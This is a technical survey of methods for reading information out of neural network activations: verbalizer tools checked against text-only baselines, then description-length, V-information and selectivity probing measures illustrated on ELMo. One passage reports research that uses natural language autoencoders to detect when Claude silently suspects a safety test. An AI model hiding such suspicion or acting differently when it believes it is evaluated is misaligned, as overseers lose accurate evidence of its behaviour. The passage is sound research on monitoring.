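A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Some newer tools translate activations into sentences, usually with a second language model, the *verbalizer*, which takes the activations and a question as input. A text-only baseline matters even more for these tools than for probes, because if the verbalizer can recover the original text from the activations, it can answer many questions from that text alone, without using anything the first model inferred from it. Nikolaou and colleagues' results on injectivity suggest that the text is often recoverable.

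*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two such methods, Patchscopes and LIT, with a language model that received only the text. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into another run of a model, without extra training. LIT trains the verbalizer on questions and answers, and gives it the activations of every token. The test questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the model under study and the verbalizer, LIT averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only model 64%. With Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the text-only model 68%.

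This doesn't prove that the tools were only recovering the input text from the activations, but we can't tell from these questions whether they did anything more. To test whether the text could be recovered, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructions. This method scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% on athletes' sports, compared with 84% for LIT.

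A better test uses facts that the first model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people, then asked the verbalizer about those people. When the biographies followed stereotypes, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details so that names no longer predicted countries, it was right 3% of the time. Its earlier answers had apparently been based on the names. In a third version, with made-up details, both tools scored zero on all six questions, although the first model had learned the answers. That version was especially hard because the verbalizer had to produce words that were new to it.

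They also did the reverse, training only the verbalizer on the biographies. A faithful tool should then have reported nothing, but LIT gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on far more varied data, about a million examples, for models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. They report that these verbalizers, which they call *activation oracles*, could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model and that did not appear in the input, even though they had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. This is the best evidence so far that such tools can do more than read the text, because a text-only reader has no access to those facts.

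The oracles did much worse on other tasks. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) point out that about 600,000 of the training examples asked for words before or after a given position, which trains the oracles to recover text. They call the resulting problem "text inversion". To test for it, they gave Qwen3 32B two versions of maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's reasoning about both versions. Because the words were the same, any difference in the oracle's answers had to come from the activations. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

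In another test, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. That fell to about 5% after Jakkli and colleagues removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. The choice of baseline mattered here too. A text-only model explained none of 181 cases correctly when given only the few words around the change of direction, but it explained 51 when also given the user's question.

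The oracles were somewhat sensitive to activations. When the researchers pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before the output had visibly changed, while a language model given the output detected nothing unusual. But on topics censored in China, an ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript did about as well as the oracle. The oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations, probably because its training had weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen.

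*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these results were too pessimistic. On one test for flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But in 83% of random pairs of one case with flattery and one without, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the case with flattery. The number of activations also mattered. When explaining Qwen3-8B's changes of direction, the oracle matched a text-only model once it had activations from about 20 tokens, and beat it with 50.

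They improved the training data and built a set of tests meant to resist text inversion, including one that uses the same words in different contexts. After adjusting for chance, their oracle scored 0.435 on these tests, compared with 0.244 for the original. On narrow tasks, though, specially trained oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* are trained differently. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one model describes an activation and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. This training rewards descriptions for including whatever helps the rebuilding, and details of the input text help a lot. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five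 of their main tests, so they use those tests only to compare autoencoders with each other.

The most important use of these descriptions is to detect when Claude suspects a safety test but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, but a reader could often tell the transcripts apart too, so this is weak evidence about what Claude represents. The detector also flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing tests, as one would expect if the descriptions partly follow the topic. Changing Claude's activations gave better evidence. When the researchers altered them to make Claude more or less suspicious, the descriptions changed as predicted, even in transcripts where Claude hardly ever mentioned being tested.

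In one case, the descriptions helped researchers find a problem they would have been unlikely to discover from the text alone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language before Claude used it, as if the user were not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

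Some new tools are still trained partly to recover text from activations. For example, the verbalizer in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first learns to reproduce the source text. This may be a sensible way to teach a model to read activations, but it makes a text-only comparison even more necessary.

The closest equivalent of conditional probing would be to train one verbalizer on the text and activations together and another on the text alone. Bauer and colleagues tried something close to the text-only version by training a model on the same tasks as their oracle but giving it the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They also argue that oracles would still be useful if the two performed equally, since a researcher may want to know whether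 a particular activation contains some information. But for someone who only wants to monitor what a model is doing, equal performance would mean that reading the text works just as well.

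## How much data and model complexity does it take to read a property out?

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how many labelled examples the probe needed or how complicated a rule it had to learn. Hewitt and Liang's MLP got more than 90% of both the real and the arbitrary tags right, although it could learn the arbitrary ones only by memorising them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed using bits to measure how much data and complexity a probe needs.

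### Sending the labels

Suppose a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, both have the representation h of every word in a dataset. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label y probability p(y | h), Alice can encode that label in −log₂ p(y | h) bits. The total for the dataset is the probe's cross-entropy times the number of labels, so Alice needs fewer bits when the probe predicts the labels better.

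But Bob doesn't have the trained probe. Its weights depend on labels he hasn't received yet, so Alice's message has to convey the probe as well. The *description length* is the total number of bits needed to convey the labels and the probe. If the probe memorised a tag for every word, Alice could send the labels in few bits but would need many to convey the probe.

There are two ways to convey the probe, and a small example shows how they are related. Alice and Bob know that one of 1,024 equally plausible rules determines a series of yes-or-no labels, and that each new label will eliminate half of the remaining rules. Alice could send the number of the correct rule, which takes 10 bits, and Bob could then work out every label himself. Or she could send the labels one at a time. Each of the first ten takes 1 bit, because half of the remaining rules predict yes and half predict no. After that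 only one rule is left, so the other labels need no bits. The total is 10 bits whether it measures the complexity of the rule or the number of examples Bob needs to find it.

### The variational code

In a *two-part code*, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, which is a probability density over possible weights, and on a precision ε for each weight. A probe with m weights, written together as θ, then has a total cost of

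−log₂ [α(θ) εᵐ] − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here α(θ)εᵐ is roughly the prior probability of the small region of weights that rounds to θ. This is wasteful for neural networks, because Alice uses bits to send exact values for many weights that could change a lot without affecting the predictions.

The *variational code* avoids this waste. Training finds a distribution β over weights that work well, and Alice draws θ from β at random. The draw uses up −log₂ [β(θ)εᵐ] random bits. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, work out β and reconstruct the random bits she used. Those bits could have been part of some other message, so Alice can count them as a refund. The net cost of the weights is

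−log₂ [α(θ) εᵐ] + log₂ [β(θ) εᵐ] = log₂ [β(θ) / α(θ)]

The precision cancels. The average of this cost over β is a KL divergence, so the whole code has an expected length of

L_var = D(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

For example, a single weight might have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If any value drawn from the prior works equally well, β equals α and describing the weight takes no bits. If the weight has to stay near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, describing it takes about 2.6 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes about 5.9 bits.

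Training minimises L_var directly. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing hidden units, so training also shrank the probe. Each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first contextual layer, training left 55 and 35 units in the probe for real part-of-speech tags, and 272 and 260 in the probe for random tags.

### The online code

The *online code*, also called the prequential code, never transmits any weights:

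1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed, the training procedure and a way of dividing the data into blocks. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks. The first held 0.1% of the data, and each later one roughly doubled the amount sent so far.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block with a uniform code, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure, so they get the same probe.
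4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, at −log₂ p(y | h) bits for each label.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the labels. The description length is the sum of all the costs.

If the blocks end after t₁, t₂, …, t_S examples, and pⱼ is the probe trained on the first tⱼ of them, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ Σ log₂ pⱼ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the inner sum covers the examples of the block after tⱼ. An experimenter doesn't have to send anything to anyone. It is enough to train ten ordinary probes on growing portions of the data and add up their losses on the blocks that follow. A representation that lets a probe predict well after a few hundred examples gets a short code, because the later blocks, which contain most of the data, are then cheap.

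The online code has no separate term for the probe. Voita and Titov estimate one by taking the total online code length and subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final probe, trained on all the data.

### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov's training data had 950,028 words and 45 possible tags. A uniform code needs log₂ 45, or about 5.49 bits, for each tag, or about 5,095 kbits in total (1 kbit is 1,024 bits). With the vectors of ELMo's first contextual layer, the online code took 96 kbits, an average of 0.10 bits per tag and a compression of about 53. About 5.1 of the 96 kbits encode the first block, which takes the same number of bits for every representation.

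Some tags are far more common than others, so Alice could beat the uniform code by many bits without looking at any representation. The differences between code lengths are therefore more informative than the compression figures.

The table compares real tags with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word type an arbitrary tag. The probes are MLPs with two hidden layers, and code lengths are in kbits.

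| ELMo layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| Embedding | Random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| First contextual | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| First contextual | Random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |

On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but sending the random tags took 302 kbits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov conclude that minimum description length (MDL) gives the correct result and accuracy does not.

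That criticism of accuracy seems unfair. An embedding and a random tag both depend only on the word, so a probe with enough examples can learn nearly all of the random tags. It can't determine from the embedding whether "book" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The accuracies correctly describe what a probe can predict after training on about 950,000 labels, while the code lengths also account for the data or model complexity needed to reach that accuracy.

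With much more text, even the total code length should eventually be greater for the real tags than for the random ones. An efficient code needs bits for a word's random tag only once, when the word first appears, but it needs bits for an ambiguous word's real tag every time. New words become rarer as a text gets longer, while ambiguous words keep recurring.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten settings of a nonlinear probe, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight settings and higher for the real tags in the two smallest probes. The random tags had the longer code in all ten settings, but the size of the difference varied. The online code for real tags stayed between 163 and 173 kbits, while the one for random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kbits and was longest for the smallest probes.

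### Trained and random networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the embedding layer. The copy kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measures only what the trained higher layers add. They used a larger set of tasks, including semantic roles (such as who did something and to whom) and coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). Each cell gives accuracy and the online code length in kbits.

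| Property | Embedding only | First layer, random | First layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
| Type of named entity | 92.3%, 40 | 93.5%, 35 | 95.0%, 27 |
| Semantic role | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |
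| Relation between two nouns | 55.8%, 15.9 | 69.1%, 11.8 | 75.2%, 8.8 |

The trained layer gave the shortest code for every property, but the share of its advantage over the embedding that came from training varied a lot. For part of speech, the trained layer's code was 270 kbits shorter than the embedding's, and the random layer's was 168 kbits shorter. For types of phrase, the trained layer's code was 579 kbits shorter and the random layer's only 68.

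According to the paper, context helps the random network at most half as much as the trained one. This is true of the compression ratios, but measured in bits, the random layer's saving was 62% of the trained layer's on part of speech and 68% on grammatical relations. The ratios exaggerate the difference because when a code is already short, saving a few more kbits raises the compression ratio a lot.

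Code length is also not always more sensitive than accuracy. On part of speech, the random network made almost twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%, a gap of 2.1 points in accuracy), while its code was 53% longer.

The two codes usually agreed. The one exception in this table is coreference, where the random layer lengthened the online code from 60 to 65 kbits but shortened the variational code from 57.4 to 54.5 kbits and slightly improved accuracy.

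### The score depends on the size of the dataset

Whitney and colleagues describe all these measures with one graph of a probe's held-out loss against the number of examples used to train it.

| Measure | Feature of the graph |
|---|---|
| Held-out loss of an ordinary probe | Height of the curve at n examples |
| Mutual information | Height that the curve approaches with unlimited data and an unrestricted probe |
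| Online description length | Area under the curve from 0 to n |
| ε sample complexity | Number of examples at which the curve falls to a chosen loss ε |
| Surplus description length | Area between the curve and the level ε |

The curves for two representations can cross, so description length can favour one representation on a small dataset and the other on a large one. When ELMo's layers were probed for part-of-speech tags with 461 examples, the code based on the embedding layer was 12% shorter than the one based on the first contextual layer. With 474,838 examples, it was 76% longer. An experimenter with only the small dataset would have concluded that context makes part of speech harder to read out.

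Whitney and colleagues therefore proposed the last two measures in the table. An experimenter first decides what loss ε would count as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the number of examples a probe needs to reach it, and the surplus description length is

Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the average held-out loss after n examples. Once the probe reaches ε, more data doesn't change either measure (assuming that more data never makes the probe worse). If the dataset is too small, the experimenter gets a lower bound rather than a misleading ranking. With 461 examples, no ELMo layer had reached the target, so all that could be said was that each needed more than 461. With the full dataset, the first contextual layer got there after 237,967 examples, and the embedding layer never did.

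The measures can also disagree on a large dataset. With 31,936 handwritten digits, description length ranked the features of an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild the digits) slightly ahead of the raw pixels, even though a probe on the pixels had just reached the target loss and a probe on the autoencoder's features had not. The autoencoder's features had been much easier to learn from at the start, and the description length still included that early advantage.

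But the answer now depends on ε. In the earlier example, one representation holds 100 raw bits that determine a label, and the other holds a noisy copy of the label that is right 90% of the time. A probe on the copy can't get its loss below 0.47 bits. If ε is 0.5 bits, the copy wins, because a probe needs only a few examples to reach that loss. The raw bits win if ε is 0.4 bits, because no amount of data would get a probe on the copy that low. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the held-out loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs, which at least guarantees that the target is reachable from those inputs. An engineer who knows how much loss is acceptable in a product has a better reason for choosing a particular ε than someone who wants to know what a network represents.

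### The prior and the learning algorithm

Description length also depends on the prior in the variational code and on the training procedure in the online code. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, a weight encoded to a precision of 0.1 takes about 3.3 more bits. If all of the roughly 46,000 weights in a linear probe on ELMo were encoded to that precision, the wider prior would add about 150 kbits, more than the entire online code for the real tags.

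Alice can partly solve this problem by trying several probes and telling Bob which one gave the shortest code. Naming one of ten agreed settings takes only 3.3 bits in total, so there is little reason to report a code from a badly tuned probe. Whitney and colleagues also suggest combining several learning algorithms, for example by switching from one to another as the data grows. Neither remedy helps if none of the probes tried is suitable, as with the recurrent networks that stored symbols by size.

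Pimentel and Cotterell make the reader's starting point part of the definition. Their reader has a prior over the weights of a probe and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing a dataset d of N labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

I(R → Y | d) = H(Y | d) − H(Y | R, d)

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies. They measure how many bits it would take to encode new labels using the reader's predictions, first without the representation and then with it.

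A bad prior can make the result negative. Suppose the representation and the label are two independent coin tosses, but the reader expects them to match and gives the matching label a probability of 2/3 before seeing any data. Encoding the label then takes 0.58 bits when the two match and 1.58 bits when they don't, an average of 1.08 bits. Without the representation, the reader would have given each label a probability of 1/2, and encoding it would have taken 1 bit. The representation therefore provides −0.08 bits, although its ordinary mutual information with the label is zero.

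If Alice uses the online code to send one label at a time, the total number of bits that the representation is expected to save her is the sum of the Bayesian mutual information at N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure because it settles at a finite value as data accumulates, while the description length grows forever. They show that the surplus over the true entropy also grows forever if the weights are continuous, since more data keeps adding detail about the weights' exact values. The surplus doesn't grow forever if it is measured from an ε that the probe's loss falls below after finitely many examples.

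Dividing the description length by the number of labels would also keep it finite, but the part due to learning would shrink toward zero as labels were added. In the example with 1,024 rules, the 10 bits needed to find the right one come to 1 bit per label after ten labels and 0.01 after a thousand. Plotting the whole curve across dataset sizes is more informative. Pimentel and Cotterell did this with probes trained on 50 dataset sizes in each of four languages, from a single example to all the available text. In English, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText on part-of-speech tags, as expected, because both identify only the word. The curves also showed that information was easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa.

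In the earlier Pareto experiments, part-of-speech tagging seemed too easy a task to distinguish representations, which led to a call for harder tasks. Pimentel and Cotterell reply that tagging is hard enough when labels are scarce. However, their probes were only approximately Bayesian, because they used the single most probable setting of the weights instead of averaging over all the settings that fit the data. Using the single most probable setting amounts to ordinary training with weight decay.

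Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, treat the choice between representations as Bayesian model selection. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, and a representation is useful for a task if it gives a probe the right bias. The standard Bayesian score for this is the *evidence*, the probability of all the labels averaged over the prior:

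p(Y | R) = ∫ α(θ) Π p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) dθ

A flexible probe can have low evidence if nearly all the weights its prior allows predict other labels, even when some choice of weights fits the labels. In the example with 1,024 rules, only one rule fits a long series of labels, so the evidence is 1/1,024. Its negative logarithm is 10 bits, the same as the description length.

The negative logarithm of the evidence is the length of an online code for an ideal Bayesian reader who receives one label at a time. It is also the minimum length of a variational code for a given prior. A variational code exceeds this minimum by the KL divergence between its approximate posterior over the weights, β, and the true posterior, so a poor approximation makes a representation look worse than it is. The evidence depends on the prior, but it is a principled way to compare priors and probes as well as representations.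 In tests on words, pairs of words and sentences, Immer and colleagues found that fastText sometimes offers a better inductive bias than BERT.

### What the extra bits measure

An online code is longer than it would be if Bob had the final probe from the start. Two papers from 2026 analyse this difference for the training of whole networks rather than probes.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, wanted to know whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an ability it already has or teaches it a new one. They define

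excess description length = L_online − n × L_test

where L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Whitney and colleagues' surplus requires a target loss, but this quantity needs only an ordinary training run and a test set. It can't be negative on average as long as training doesn't make predictions on new data worse.

If a separate coin toss decides each label, Alice needs about n bits to send n labels, and encoding another n labels with the final model would also take about n bits. The excess is therefore about zero, even if the model memorises all its training data. With the 1,024 rules, the excess is 10 bits once the learner has found the right rule.

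The result for coin tosses does not apply to Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each word in that task keeps its random tag in new sentences. A probe that memorises those tags predicts them well on test data and has a large excess description length. In probing, a large excess therefore means that the probe learned a lot from its labels, not that the representation is good. A representation from which a property is easy to read should give both a low final loss and a small excess.

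Donoway and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning. They report that, in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the excess per token fell steadily with more data when training brought out an existing ability, but rose at first when it taught a new one.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's loss on its training labels instead of its loss on new ones. The result, called the *regret*, is the same estimate that Voita and Titov used for the description length of a probe. Yang and colleagues proved a version of a long-standing informal argument that the regret must include a description of the trained network, since Bob ends up with the network as well as the labels.

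Their argument is short if training is deterministic. Keep the inputs fixed and let the labels vary as they do in the real world, with probabilities P(Y). Training turns each possible set of labels into some weights θ, which gives a distribution T(θ) over trained networks. Write q_θ(Y) for the probability that the final network gives the labels, and q_online(Y) for the probability that corresponds to the online code. Then

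regret = log₂ q_θ(Y) − log₂ q_online(Y)

Now assume that q_θ(Y) is at least T(Y | θ), the probability that the labels were Y given that training produced θ. By Bayes' rule, T(Y | θ) equals P(Y) / T(θ), so

regret ≥ −log₂ T(θ) + log₂ [P(Y) / q_online(Y)]

The last term averages to a KL divergence, which is never negative. So the expected regret is at least the average of −log₂ T(θ), the number of bits needed to identify the network that training produced.

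The middle assumption is demanding. Yang and colleagues expect it to hold when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights, but they can't check it directly. At the precision computers normally use, changing one label will usually change the weights at least slightly. The weights then identify the labels, so T(Y | θ) is 1 and the assumption requires a perfect fit. Many probes fit far less well than that, so the theorem gives only loose support for interpreting a probe's regret as its complexity.

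In experiments with 540 image classifiers, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test loss and training loss. Much of this correlation follows from how regret is defined. The length of an online code is almost entirely the sum of losses on blocks that the network hasn't trained on yet. Subtracting the final training loss gives the regret, which is therefore close to the gap itself, averaged over smaller training sets. Regret is still convenient because it needs no separate test set.

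Finzi and colleagues use nearly the same area, between a model's loss curve and its final loss, as a quick estimate of *epiplexity*. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a reader with limited computation can learn from a dataset, so it is a property of the data and the reader rather than of a network's representations.

### A current use

In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) applied the online code to Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers. They gave it pure sine waves with frequencies between 2 and 250 Hz and placed linear probes at five points in the part of the model that produces the forecast. The probes classified each wave into one of two frequency bands, for wide bands and progressively narrower ones. The researchers kept updating one probe, mixing older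 examples into each update, which takes much less computation than training a new probe for every block. They report that the internal layers preserve information about frequency.

To compare datasets of different sizes, Pagani and colleagues report the share of bits saved:

saving = 1 − L_online / L_uniform

This puts the results on a common scale, but they still depend on dataset size, because the early blocks, which take more bits per label to encode, make up a larger share of a small dataset. High values are also easy to get. With ELMo's first contextual layer, the saving was 98% for the real part-of-speech tags and still 90% for the random ones.

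A saving therefore needs a control, and Pagani and colleagues included one with random labels. But if every example gets its own random label, no probe can compress the labels in an online code, because Alice sends each label before any probe has trained on it. Such a control can catch a mistake in the procedure but not memorisation. Giving each frequency a random label, shared by all waves of that frequency, would test whether a probe can memorise which frequencies belong to which band.

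## Do the measures agree about the same network?

Researchers have applied most of these measures to ELMo, which has two contextual layers above its word embeddings. The measures differ on which of the two layers better represents part of speech.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity of the same probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
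| Online code | 96 kbits | 115 kbits | 1 |
| Baselined V-information | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 1 |
| Conditional V-information | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |
| Mutual information | Same as layer 2, if both are injective | Same as layer 1 | Neither |

The accuracy and selectivity figures come from Hewitt and Liang, the code lengths from Voita and Titov, and the V-information from Hewitt and colleagues. Voita and Titov used the same newspaper text and 45 tags as Hewitt and Liang, but their probe had two hidden layers, while Hewitt and Liang's was linear. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on a different collection of texts, with 17 coarser tags. It therefore makes sense to compare the two layers within a row, but not to compare the size of the gap across rows.

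### Why selectivity favours layer 2

From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 points on the control task's arbitrary tags (from 71.2% to 65.2%). Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the control task, therefore rose by 5.4 points, although the probe was slightly worse at tagging.

Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are harder to recognise from layer 2 than from layer 1 because layer 2 is further from the word embeddings. Voita and Titov's results support this, since the online code for arbitrary tags took 515 kbits with layer 1 and 717 kbits with layer 2.

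Subtracting a control also reverses the order of the layers when the measure is bits, so the reversal does not come from using accuracy. In those figures, the code for arbitrary tags is 419 kbits longer than the code for real tags on layer 1 and 602 kbits longer on layer 2.

A layer can therefore become more selective by losing information. Suppose an experimenter appends each word's embedding to its layer 2 vector. The new vector contains everything the old one did, and a probe can ignore the addition. Voita and Titov's probes got 96.3% of the arbitrary tags right from the embeddings and 89.4% from layer 2, so control accuracy should rise by about 7 points. Accuracy on the real tags was already 97.3%, so it can rise by at most 2.7 points. Selectivity would fall even though the new vector contains more information.

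Selectivity is still useful for detecting what a probe relies on. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained recurrent network that reads ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe on it scored 96.3%, almost as much as on ELMo's layer 2, but its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 on layer 2, because words were much easier to recognise in the untrained network. The probe on layer 2 reached similar accuracy with less help from word identity, an effect of ELMo's training that accuracy alone might not reveal.

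Hewitt and Liang say that every probe was more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1, for both part of speech and grammatical dependencies. But in their table, the bilinear probe for dependencies had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

### What each figure is good for

For someone building a tagger from a frozen ELMo layer, accuracy is the relevant measure, and layer 1 is the better choice. Its 0.6-point lead amounts to about 240 of the 40,117 words in the development set, and it shrinks with a more powerful probe. Hewitt and Liang's MLP scored 97.3% on layer 1 and 97.0% on layer 2. With Voita and Titov's larger MLP, which layer was more accurate depended on the random seed. Layer 1 led 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led 97.48% to 97.38% with another.

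The online code is more relevant if labelled examples are scarce. Its ranking of the layers was also more stable. Across ten probe sizes, layer 1 always gave the shorter code, at 87 to 96 kbits compared with 107 to 116 for layer 2. On a larger dataset, with a different version of ELMo, the code took 192 kbits with layer 1 and 216 with layer 2.

Layer 1 isn't better than layer 2 for every property, though. The online code was slightly shorter with layer 2 for types of named entity (26 kbits against 27) and for relations between two nouns (8.6 against 8.8), and accuracy was also higher with layer 2 on both tasks. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse on all seven of the tasks they tested, but that is true only of their variational code.

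Comparing the two kinds of V-information helps explain why layer 1 is ahead on part of speech. A layer scores lower on baselined V-information if it has lost information about which words it represents. Conditional V-information removes this penalty, and Hewitt and colleagues found that layer 1's lead fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits when they used it. Giving the probe the embedding added 0.04 bits on layer 2 but only 0.02 on layer 1, as expected if layer 2 has lost more of the words' identity.

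Easier access to word identity therefore accounts for part of layer 1's advantage, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but layer 1 also seems to hold slightly more of what context reveals about a word's grammar.

The remaining difference is only 0.02 bits, and the published figures are rounded to 0.01. With finer English tags, the conditional figures were 0.21 and 0.20 bits. The estimates also contain some error. For sentiment, layer 1 had 0.18 bits of baselined V-information and 0.17 of conditional, but with ideal probes the conditional figure would be at least as large as the baselined one. The sentiment estimates are probably noisier than those for part of speech, because sentiment has one label per sentence instead of one per word. It is still reasonable to call the layers nearly tied on what they add to the embedding.

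Mutual information would be the same for both layers if each word's vector identified its sentence and position. That is plausible for ELMo, although the proof that causal transformers are injective doesn't cover it. Better probes mostly make the two layers look more alike, as we would expect if they are approaching the same value for both.

### The same problem in newer models

Word identity also becomes harder to read in the later layers of more recent models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes identified inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every depth. Accuracy on lexemes started at 80% to 100% and declined in the later layers. The decline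 was steepest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. Li and Subramani conclude that the high accuracy on lexemes in early layers comes mostly from "surface correlations". A simpler explanation is that the lexeme task and its control task are almost the same, since both require the probe to recognise a word form and recall its label. Even a representation that identified every word perfectly would have selectivity near zero, because a probe could do well on both tasks. Selectivity therefore can't show whether a network represents word identity.

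The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 features of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. Most of the features came from human ratings or experiments. Five of the models were encoders, which read text in both directions, and five were decoders, which predict the next token. The table gives the share of cases in which the best layer was in the last fifth of the network.

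| Models | By R² | By selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders, such as BERT Large | 29.66% | 7.41% |
| Decoders, such as Qwen3-32B | 0.52% | 0.86% |

The researchers conclude that the final layers are rarely the best place to look for this information. Both measures support this for decoders, but for encoders, selectivity supports it much more strongly than R² does.

Memorising words can't explain the difference between the measures. Tikhomirova and Wulff's control shuffled the feature values among words, and each word was a single example, so the probe had never seen the test words. The control scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, because the probes fitted noise in the training words and then predicted the test words less accurately than the average would have. Subtracting these negative scores raises the result most for layers whose probes overfit the shuffled values most. The probes' penalty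 on large weights restrains them less when a layer's vectors are longer, so the increase may depend partly on the scale of each layer. For an experiment like this one, R² on new words is easier to interpret without the subtraction.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that control tasks and control functions, which remove information from the representation, are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe.

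Their argument measures both in cross-entropy. A probe's cross-entropy on the real labels is H(Y) − I(Y; R) plus its KL divergence. With C for the random label, subtracting the real task's cross-entropy from the control task's gives

CE(C) − CE(Y) = I(Y; R) − I(C; R) + H(C) − H(Y) + KL(C) − KL(Y)

The two entropies don't depend on the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz also treat I(C; R) as a constant, because they take random labels to be independent of the representation. The criterion then equals I(Y; R), apart from a constant and an error of KL(Y) − KL(C). The gain from a control function compares a probe on the representation with a probe on the control vector, and its error is also the difference between the two probes' KL divergences.

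Errors of the same form need not be equal. Zhu and Rudzicz show that they differ only by a constant if both controls are perfectly random, so that neither control probe can learn anything beyond the overall frequencies of the labels. Neither of the original methods meets this condition. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, accuracy on the arbitrary tags ranged from 64.0% to 94.1% depending on the probe, and selectivity is meant to measure that variation. Pimentel and colleagues' control vectors were also informative because they identified the word.

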